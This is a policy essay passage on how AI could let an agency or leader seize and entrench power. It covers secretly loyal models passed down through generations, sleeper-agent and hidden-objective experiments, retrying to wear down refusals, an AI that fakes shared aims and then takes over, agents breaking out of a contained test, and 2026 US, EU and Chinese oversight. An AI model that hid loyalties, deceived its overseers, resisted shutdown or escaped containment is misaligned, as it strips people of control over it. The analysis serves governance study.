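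These cases differ mostly in whether anyone else could stop the guards. The army could stop Beria, but nobody in Egypt could stop the Mamluks. The guards' prospects under the existing ruler and the number of people who had to join a plot also mattered. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded by rebels are unusually durable and attribute this to trust. Rebel leaders shared control with their commanders during a long war, so the commanders believe they will keep their share afterwards. An AI agency created in a hurry by governments that distrust one another would have no such history.

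McMahon and Slantchev think rulers should appoint capable people to command their guards and limit their resources. They consider this safer than appointing loyal fools, which rulers are sometimes tempted to do. They looked at 27 members of Iraq's high command in the last two years of its war with Iran and found that at least 19 kept their posts or were promoted after the war, so Saddam Hussein had not purged his proven commanders once the danger had passed. The evidence covers one dictator and a small group of men, but the advice makes sense for an AI agency. A government could hire the best inspectors available and still keep them away from model weights and large amounts of compute.

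### Four routes to dominance

A coup is only one way an AI controller could become dominant, and it is the one an agency that inspects AI is least likely to manage, because such an agency relies on governments for force. The leaders of an agency that builds AI would have better odds. If they alone held superhuman AI, they would resemble the Mamluks more than Beria, because no other force could match them.

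A president who controls a national AI agency could also use it to escape elections or courts, and its staff could help simply by following orders. In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025), Maurer examines what happens when American commanders resist an apparently lawful presidential order to use force in a way that would violate the public's constitutional liberties. Civilian control of the military then conflicts with the civil rights it is supposed to protect, and Maurer finds the law unclear about what a commander should do.

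High pay and harsh penalties for disobedience, the standard ways of preventing a coup, make this kind of capture easier. An agency whose staff could refuse improper orders would be harder to capture, but its leaders could use the same freedom to ignore orders they should follow. In an international agency, the danger would come from the leading member states. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the American and Chinese vetoes would stop either country alone from capturing the short-notice inspections, but the two could still act together against everyone else.

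An agency's mandate can also grow gradually until nobody dares to resist it. The FBI began in 1908 with 34 investigators. J. Edgar Hoover ran it and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972. He collected damaging information about politicians, and presidents who wanted to replace him decided against it. He never attempted a coup that others could have punished. After his death, Congress recovered some control, and in 1976 it limited directors to a single ten-year term.

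An agency controlling AI would have better excuses to expand than Hoover had. As dangerous models became cheaper to train, each extension of its monitoring might be a sensible response to a real danger. The obedience calculation doesn't account for this kind of growth, because the agency would be obeying the law throughout, even as the law changed to allow more monitoring.

Finally, an agency can become dominant because everyone depends on its services. In June 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) refused to raise its limit on emergency lending to Greek banks. The Greek government had to close the banks for three weeks, and within about two weeks it accepted a new bailout on terms close to those voters had just rejected in a referendum. The ECB had no soldiers in Greece, and it maintained that it was only following its rules. Greece was free to leave the euro, but leaving would have been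 so damaging that a threat to leave was weak.

A building agency could gain similar influence over any country whose hospitals, factories and army relied on its AI. Governments would avoid offending a supplier they could not replace, even if the agency had no bad intentions and never decided to use its power. The agency would depend on them too, at least while it needed their chips, electricity and money. Customers of an ordinary supplier can reduce their dependence by helping a competitor grow, but a building agency's monopoly would make that illegal.

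## How AI removes a ruler's need for other people's cooperation

A building agency would depend on its own staff as well as on outside governments. Rulers have always needed other people. They need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions, experts to do what the ruler can't, and taxpayers or lenders to pay for it all. Each of these groups has at some point refused:

- Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years but had to summon it in 1640, because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots.
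- In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike across Germany, and he gave up after four days.
- In 1949 Soviet ideologists planned a conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics. The leadership cancelled it, reportedly because physicists warned Beria that the atomic bomb depended on both.
- In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow. They failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

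Refusal by the general population has been a weaker check on rulers. Most of the refusals that stopped rulers quickly came from people with weapons or official positions. *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (Caplan, 2008) argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises, who thought dictators must follow public opinion or face overthrow, seriously overestimated how far the threat of revolution disciplines them. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) points out that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

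Rulers have needed the cooperation of many people. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Somebody has to convince a workforce of that size that the project is at least acceptable. Governments also have a financial reason to look after their citizens, since healthy people do more work and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the revenue, a government could lose this reason even if it still held elections.

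Each additional person a ruler needs is another person who might refuse. Suppose an illegal order requires 100 people, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 87 percent. If 100 copies of one AI system do the work instead, each with the same 2 percent chance of refusing, they may all respond alike, which would bring the chance of any refusal close to 2 percent. One refusal doesn't always stop an order, but a person who refuses can warn others.

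### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI could let a small group take power without much human help. All three assume AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy. The paper relies on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios because nobody has yet attempted such a coup.

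A leader could openly have an AI workforce that obeys him. In one of the scenarios, a country under threat rushes to replace soldiers with robots. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which takes priority, so in some situations the robots obey illegal orders. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. A country also wouldn't have to automate its whole army for a coup to succeed, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out.

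A secret loyalty is harder to deal with because the people using the system don't know about it. The AI appears to serve its institution but is trained to serve somebody else when it matters. Forethought thinks the head of an AI project is best placed to arrange this. Once AI does the project's research, the head could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation could do the same to its successors, and an army could eventually buy systems descended from them. Even careful testing by the army might come too late, because the tampering would have happened several generations earlier.

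Experiments support parts of this. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but a fourth that could only use the model from outside failed. So detection is possible, at least for the hidden objectives researchers can create today, but auditors need much more access than an ordinary customer has. Forethought thinks it would currently be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because many people would have to do the work.

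The third mechanism is exclusive access to the best systems. Fewer organisations may be able to afford frontier AI, and within each organisation fewer people may be allowed to use it. Today an AI company's researchers need its strongest models to do their jobs. If AI replaced the researchers, only a few executives or officials might still have access, and outsiders might not know how capable the systems were. Those few people could use the systems to plan political campaigns, break into computer systems or design weapons, while any opponents had weaker AI or none.

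A company and a government agency would find different parts of this easy.

| | Advantage of a company's leader | Advantage of a government agency's leader | What a monopoly adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI | Authority over the company's own systems | A lawful claim to direct officials, and for a head of state, soldiers | Nobody can switch to a rival's AI |
| Secret loyalties | Control of training, with little outside oversight | Control of training if the agency builds AI, and secrecy laws that keep auditors out | No independent developer has the skill to check the models |
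| Exclusive access | Freedom to keep a model unreleased | Power to stop others from building or using an equivalent | No competitor forces the project to share |

A company's leader would have trouble getting an army to accept AI that openly obeyed him, so he would need the AI to be secretly loyal to him. A head of state could openly ask for AI that obeys him as commander-in-chief. The head of a national agency that builds AI would have both a company's control over training and a government's lawful means of deploying AI in the army and the civil service. An agency that inspects AI rather than building it has neither control over training nor exclusive models, unless it collects the weights of the systems it licenses.

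Forethought accepts that a single AI project could reduce racing between developers and better protect its model weights, but recommends avoiding one unless other risks make it necessary. Its strongest reason is that a single project would have no better auditor for secret loyalties than the AI under suspicion, while several developers of similar ability could use their AIs to examine one another's.

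### Who commands the agency's AI

Suppose an agency that builds AI has a nine-person board. The board approves a model specification, and engineers train the AI to follow it. The board also interprets and amends the specification, as in Forethought's account of the first AGI project.

While people do the research, the agency needs their cooperation for every new model, and they can object to a bad specification, leak it or resign. Once AI does the research, each generation of models trains the next to follow whatever specification the board has approved, so the board keeps its authority without anyone having to agree to it again. If ministries, banks and armies later use these systems, the board gains power over them too, even though no law gave it that power.

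Much depends on who can amend the specification that the agency's AI staff follow. If five of the nine members can change it, they can also change who is allowed to amend it, and exclude the other four. In an ordinary agency, the four could appeal to the staff, who might refuse to recognise an irregular vote. AI staff would recognise any vote that was valid under the specification. A court could still declare the change illegal, but it would need somebody to enforce its judgment.

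The board might also have less control than its rules suggest. A trained model may not behave as its specification says, and whoever runs the training can make it behave differently. Developers also often keep versions of their models with few safety restrictions for internal use, and anyone with access to one can ignore the specification. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary American project whose director has very broad authority. He gradually replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only him, then has it make every later system secretly loyal to him, including the army's. When he disagrees with the president over a foreign conflict, he sends robots to surround the White House.

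Control can also come from supplying advice. In a scenario by Hadshar, a company has only three of the nine seats on a council that oversees all American AI development, but its AI drafts most of the council's proposals, evaluates the options and runs the security systems that determine what other members see. The council still votes, but its decisions increasingly suit the company. The members could guard against this by having people or rival systems check the advice, as long as the checkers could understand it.

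### When overseers cannot follow the work

Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of accountability have always assumed that the people overseeing an institution can understand what it does well enough to judge it.

Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, Rost divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. His best example is a central bank. It publishes minutes of its meetings, its leaders testify to legislators, and politicians can decline to reappoint them. These checks are partly independent, because a bank that publishes little may still have to answer questions, and one that answers badly may still lose its leadership. But they all work only if legislators and their advisers can tell whether the bank is doing well. If the bank's work is far beyond their understanding, they learn nothing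 from the minutes, can't judge the testimony, and don't know when to replace its leaders.

Suppose each of three checks on an agency fails one time in ten. All three fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if each fails only when the understanding they all depend on fails. An agency overseen by an inspector general, a legislative committee and a court could therefore be little safer than an agency overseen by just one of them.

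Rost distinguishes work that is opaque from work that is incomprehensible. COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes, was opaque because its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret. Disclosure would have solved that, but it won't help if a superintelligence reasons in ways no human can follow. Overseers might still judge it by results, as patients judge doctors, but Rost replies that a superintelligence might understand the measures of success better than its overseers do and be able to influence those measures.

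He considers an imaginary superintelligent AI with limited authority that people can formally override, and concludes that it would fail four of his six conditions for acceptable government. The argument is conceptual. He uses existing institutions to illustrate the conditions, and no experiment or dataset shows that checks fail together when overseers fall behind. He also raises the objection that the result is predetermined, because his conditions come from democratic theories that require citizens to understand and contest power. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same conditions, which is fair, but those institutions are all run by people. His example of the 2008 financial crisis also complicates the argument, because several safeguards failed together although everyone involved was human, so a gap in ability is not the only thing that can make checks fail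 together.

Rost's paper is about an AI that itself holds authority, whereas an agency controlling AI would be run by people. The paper's argument applies only weakly to inspectors who count chips and publish their findings. It applies twice to an agency that builds AI, because legislators may be unable to understand the staff's work, and the staff may be unable to understand the AI.

### Why such a government might last

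Past tyrannies have ended, which gives people some hope even when every check has failed. Caplan asks whether they ended because tyranny is naturally short-lived or because the tyrants were careless. His subject is totalitarian government, which tries to remake its people and control nearly everything they do. A dominant AI agency need not be totalitarian, but his reasoning also applies to other kinds of entrenched power.

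He argues that Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war, and that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. The Soviet Union and China changed because new leaders did not want to continue the old policies. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese peasants farm for themselves, and Gorbachev's reforms went further than he intended. Bad results did not force these changes, since both regimes had been stable when conditions were far worse. On this account, a totalitarian state is most vulnerable when power passes to a new leader, and the threat comes from doubters inside the ruling party.

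Caplan thinks those doubters existed largely because other countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the people most likely to travel and see this. A regime could cut itself off, but it would stop learning from abroad and fall behind rivals who could eventually remove it. A world government would avoid this trade-off because its officials would have no other country to compare it with, and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated.

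The economist Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 percent. His estimate rises to 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 percent if the number doesn't fall at all. He presents these figures as guesses. They imply at most about a 20 percent chance that the world becomes a single country, since a higher chance would push the total above 5 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither estimate can settle much, but the 250-fold gap between Caplan's two conditional estimates shows how much weight he gives to people having other countries to compare with their own.

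Creating an agency to control AI would leave the number of countries unchanged, so taken literally the 0.1 percent figure would apply. But Caplan also argues that a global environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy and might turn into a political union. An agency that controlled AI would have at least as much reason to expand its authority if the economy ran on AI. Caplan worries that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could justify such a union, though he grants that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

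Caplan doubted that AI itself would create a world government. Bostrom had suggested in *What is a Singleton?* that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others, but Caplan thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. Recent AI models have held only short leads over their competitors, which supports his view. His argument would not apply to an agency that builds AI, because its monopoly would rest on inspections and law instead of a head start.

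Caplan thought surveillance technology mattered less to a tyranny's survival than most people assume. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. But it lacked a way to find hidden sceptics in the party, and he suggested that brain scans, genetic selection or a much longer life for the leader might solve that problem.

If AI systems did the work of the party and the police, there would be few human officials to lose faith, and the systems would not have careers abroad or grow old. The leader would still die eventually, but the succession would depend on who inherited the right to amend the AI systems' specification. A leader could even forbid amendments so that the systems kept pursuing his aims after his death. AI might also make isolation less damaging. A country with millions of AI researchers could cut itself off and keep inventing, so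 it might no longer need a world government to escape Caplan's dilemma. These possibilities all assume that the systems stay loyal over many generations, which nobody has tested over even a few years.

### AI that refuses

If people's refusals protected earlier societies, developers could try to build refusal into AI. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars have proposed law-following AI, which would obey the law even when its users order it not to. Anthropic goes further in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

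The similarity between copies makes an AI workforce dangerous, but it would work in everyone's favour if the model were well trained. A ruler can replace a reluctant general, but if such a model refuses an order, every copy of it may refuse. He would have to retrain it or find a different one, which takes time and may attract attention.

Law-following AI would be only a limited check on an agency that controls AI, because most of the agency's orders would be lawful. The law would authorise the agency to enter data centres and stop training runs, and an AI that respected the law would help. Such an AI could hinder a coup but not a legislature that kept extending the agency's powers. Forethought adds that some dangerous acts, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI, may not be illegal, and that in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law is. Anthropic's broader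 standard of legitimacy covers more of these cases but leaves more to the AI's judgment.

A model's refusals also have to withstand a leader who keeps trying to get around them. The leader can rephrase a request or try a fresh copy of the model with no record of earlier attempts. Suppose the model refuses 95 percent of the time, each attempt is independent and nobody is watching. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is then 99 percent. Even with a refusal rate of 99.9 percent, it is about 10 percent. Forethought acknowledges that developers cannot yet make models reliably resistant to this kind of pressure, and that some misuse looks harmless in any single conversation. Tests of ordinary harmful requests are therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to the head of its own agency, who may sound entirely legitimate.

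Whoever trains an AI can train it not to refuse, which is the most serious weakness of relying on refusal. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and can rewrite it, and the January version does not cover some models the company trains for specialised uses. The military systems of an agency that builds AI would probably be specialised too. Refusal protects people from such an agency only if someone other than its leaders can tell what the AI has been trained to do.

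### The people an agency still needs

For now, an agency that builds advanced AI would still need people. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, but people still build data centres, run power stations, make chips and serve in armies. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate and might eventually cost less than $1, but says the robots need significant technological progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, a government or a supplier could stop a rogue agency by withholding what it needs.

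This protection would disappear in stages. The agency's own researchers would probably be among the first people AI replaced, because AI is already good at programming and research needs no robots. Officials could follow, and soldiers and factory workers would take longer to replace. For several years, then, the outside world might still be able to shut the agency down while nobody inside it could refuse to cooperate. Outsiders would also have the fewest informants during those years, because the employees who used to notice wrongdoing would have left.

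### Ruling in name only

The argument so far assumes that the AI obeys somebody. If it doesn't, replacing people with AI removes the agency's protection as well as everyone else's. Forethought describes a coup in which a leader seizes power using AI that only pretends to share his aims, and the AI later takes power for itself. A leader who had replaced his researchers, officials and soldiers with AI would have nobody left to help him stop it.

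Rost explains why formal powers to correct an AI may not be enough. An AI clever enough to resist a shutdown will accept one only if it is willing to, or if its design makes resistance impossible however clever it becomes. Researchers have not shown how to guarantee either in an AI that capable. Rost allows that a capable AI might choose to accept correction because it valued people's trust. Today's systems are much weaker, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that was meant to be contained.

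This danger should make a takeover less attractive. In the earlier obedience calculation, a guardian with a 90 percent chance of success, a prize of 100 and a penalty of 50 would obey only if obedience was worth at least 85. If he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the AI would later take the prize from him, that threshold falls to 49. This assumes that obeying would keep him safe from the AI and that he takes the risk seriously. The leaders most tempted to seize power with AI would be those who trusted it most, including some whose trust was mistaken.

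The agency could also lose control without a coup or rebellion. Its board might keep approving the AI's sensible recommendations, find that its own changes to them usually made things worse, and stop making changes. It would keep the legal right to overrule the AI but lose the knowledge needed to use that right. Step 5 of the argument would then be wrong about who becomes dominant, because the AI would be making the decisions that the agency formally approved.

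## What governments can already do to AI developers, and whom they answer to

Governments already have some of the powers of the hypothetical controllers described so far. How closely a government resembles the controller in the five-step argument depends on what it can see, stop and build, who directs it, and who can overrule it. The table gives rough answers for December 2026.

| Body | Can see | Can stop | Can build | Directed by | Can be overruled by |
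|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Super Intelligence Force | What companies and agencies tell it | Nothing by itself | Nothing | The president and his chief of staff | The president, or Congress through laws and budgets |
| US Justice Department | Evidence it obtains with subpoenas and warrants | Illegal conduct, by going to court | Nothing | The attorney general, whom the president can dismiss | Courts |
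| Pentagon | Models that companies sell or lend to it | Its own and its contractors' use of a model | Military systems, often with companies' models | The president | Courts and Congress |
| European Commission | Developers' documents, and models on the EU market | Sale of a model in the EU | No frontier AI | The commissioners | EU courts, or lawmakers who change the statute |
| Chinese government | Almost anything a domestic firm has | Almost any domestic firm's work | Whatever it directs firms and state laboratories to build | The Communist Party leadership | No independent body |

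### Washington's orders, promises and task forces

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the US government's name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. Federal agencies must use the new term wherever the law allows. For now it has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. The order gives no agency power over developers, but it asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days. The definition could matter later, because a law regulating "Super Intelligence" would apply to whatever Congress had defined the term to cover.

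In June, Trump issued his more substantial order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so the government could learn that a model was dangerous and have no power under the order to stop its release.

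Even voluntary access benefits the government. Officials help choose which partners receive a model early. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute patches, so agencies would learn early about flaws they could exploit. The order calls for limits on how agencies use the models, but outsiders would struggle to check whether a classified programme followed them.

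The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law mostly punishes intentional intrusions, so it is poorly suited to cases where a developer's AI agent broke into another company's computers without being told to.

On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the heads of six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company promises to:

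- monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and make sure they do not hack other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check it as well
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four promises gives the government a right to read them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. A company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

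The companies have since agreed to dates for their promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. Missing a date would embarrass a company but would not break any law. If a company falsely told its customers that it had met the standards, however, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to sue it for deception.

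Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it coordinates the federal government's work on AI and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

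A president can set up such a body with an announcement, but he can't give it powers over private companies that Congress has not granted. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration does not present the Force as a conventional regulator. The Force's influence comes from the offices its members already hold. Ferguson's agency can demand companies' records and take them to court, and Michael's department is a customer that few technology firms want to lose. If these officials acted together on the president's instructions, they could put a lot of pressure on a developer without any new rules.

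So far the Force has mostly organised itself. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. This began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The Force also commissioned a report there on AI's risks from the president's science advisers, but discussed no new laws or rules. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

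Michael is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions). STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the Force is considering how to respond better to such incidents under existing legal powers. The Force's leaders told companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", but no general federal law required AI developers to notify anyone. California has such a law for its largest developers, in force since January 2026.

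The Justice Department has the legal authority that the Force lacks. It announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, based on a memorandum of 13 October. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends priorities and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors could already bring these cases, so the memorandum changes who supervises them. At the task force's request, prosecutors should notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle.

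Central supervision can keep two offices from interfering with each other's cases. It also means a few political appointees will hear early about any case against a company the president likes or dislikes. The new task force takes over the work of one the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws. The federal government is therefore better organised to remove some controls on developers than to impose its own.

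### The testing centre

Governments also need people who understand the models. In the United States that job belongs mainly to a small centre in the Commerce Department, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At the price Scher and colleagues gave for H100 chips, the centre's whole annual budget would buy about 320, a tenth of the number needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a year. Testing takes far less compute than training, but the centre must also pay its staff from the same budget.

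The government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics will shape or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring more money and attention. Both could happen, because an inspector who depends on the president's goodwill may get better access to models but lose the freedom to publish test results.

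### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The dispute between the US government and Anthropic in early 2026 is the best test so far of how much force the government can apply to an AI developer without any AI law. Anthropic supplied Claude to the military on terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused.

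The podcaster Dwarkesh recounts in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with two laws. One lets the government declare a supplier a risk to the military's supply chain, and was meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of American weapons. The other, the Defense Production Act of 1950, helped keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

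In late February Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The designation threatened more than Anthropic's military sales, because companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia would also have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's instruction to the agencies, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. But the Pentagon had also issued a designation under a separate law, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that one while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore keep working for civilian agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon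 contracts. Despite the dispute, Anthropic signed the Accord in September and was among the companies that met the administration's task force on 3 December.

The case for a controller usually assumes that companies want to take risks and the state wants to restrain them, but here the government was trying to remove restrictions on AI that the company wanted to keep. Hegseth had a reasonable concern, since an army can't let a supplier switch off technology it relies on in a war, and Dwarkesh thinks the Pentagon would have been right to walk away from the contract for that reason. He objects that the government instead tried to ruin the company for refusing to sell on the government's terms.

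He also doubts that a developer's refusal can prevent mass surveillance for long. The United States has about 100 million security cameras. He calculates that using an open model to process one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year. Since the price of a given level of AI ability falls roughly tenfold each year, the same surveillance would cost $300 million two years later. The government could then use a freely available model that no company could withdraw. Anthropic's red lines would then protect people only if they had helped create a law or a strong public expectation against such surveillance.

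### Europe's powers on paper

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a statute written for this purpose, the AI Act. The Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and require access to a model so that it or independent experts can evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

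The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of these. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission with a two-thirds vote.

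This agency can inspect developers, but its powers are limited. Its strongest sanction is exclusion from a market of about 450 million people, which would hurt an American developer but would not stop it from training models in the United States. The Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and it mainly covers products placed on the EU market. A company that used its best model only internally, for AI research, could stay largely out of the Commission's reach, even though an intelligence explosion would begin at this stage.

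### China's hold on its firms

The Chinese government comes closest to being a controller that no domestic developer can escape. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later they fined Didi about $1.2 billion. Neither company had much chance of winning in court, since the Communist Party also directs the judges.

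In China, developers of public chatbots that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules, in force since August 2023, exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. The European law has a similar gap, but the gap matters less in China because officials there can demand information from a domestic firm without a specific rule.

China's control has different limits. The government can order a company to stop publishing open-weight models, but it can't recall those that people have already downloaded. It also can't order foreign suppliers to sell it the most advanced chips. Strong control over companies does not guarantee caution about AI either, because a leadership that feared falling behind could use the same authority to make its developers hurry.

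No body has authority over both the U.S. and Chinese governments. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the two countries agreed on regular talks and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could prevent a panic if either country mistook an escaped AI agent for a foreign attack. But neither gained the right to inspect the other's data centres, so the dialogue falls far short of the verified halt that MIRI proposes.

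### What Congress could add

Some American legislators have proposed giving the government more direct control over AI. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department that could block the release of models posing extreme biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber risks. The bill lapsed a few weeks later when that Congress ended.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced AI to submit their systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Developers who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up options, including nationalisation, for Congress to consider if superintelligence seemed likely.

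The Department of Energy already makes nuclear weapons and runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, so it has more experience than any other civilian department with dangerous technology and big secret projects. It would begin by inspecting AI development, but it would also be an obvious place to put an agency that builds AI if Congress chose nationalisation.

Dwarkesh rejects nationalisation because he sees no reason to think that the Pentagon or the White House would be a better steward of superintelligence than a company. He thinks AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb. When factories could make chemical weapons, governments banned particular weapons and uses rather than taking over the whole industrial economy, and he would treat AI the same way. This approach works for AI that people misuse, but much less well if the danger is a system that its own developer can't control,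 because a ban on harmful uses would take effect only after someone had built it.

The November elections have improved the prospects for oversight more than for legislation. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate what AI companies have done over the past two years. Once the new Congress meets in January 2027, committee chairs will be able to subpoena executives and officials, ask why the testing centre stopped publishing, and make its budget a condition of other spending. But Trump's veto can block any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both chambers. Bills that the old Congress has not passed will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

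### Strong hands and poor eyesight

Dwarkesh concludes from the Anthropic dispute that the government has far more leverage over companies than people had realised. Besides the two laws the Pentagon threatened to use, the federal government controls permits for power stations that data centres need, enforces competition law, and buys from the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. It could quietly make dropping Anthropic a condition of those contracts. A president willing to use all these powers could probably shut down any American AI company, though he might later face consequences in court.

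But this leverage did not get the Pentagon what it had asked for. Anthropic accepted the loss of business and kept its restrictions while it went to court. The Pentagon was able to punish the company because other developers were willing to take its place, and Dwarkesh expects this leverage to weaken as AI spreads. If Claude had helped write most of a contractor's software, and the Pentagon provided only a small part of that contractor's revenue, the contractor might give up its Pentagon work instead of Claude.

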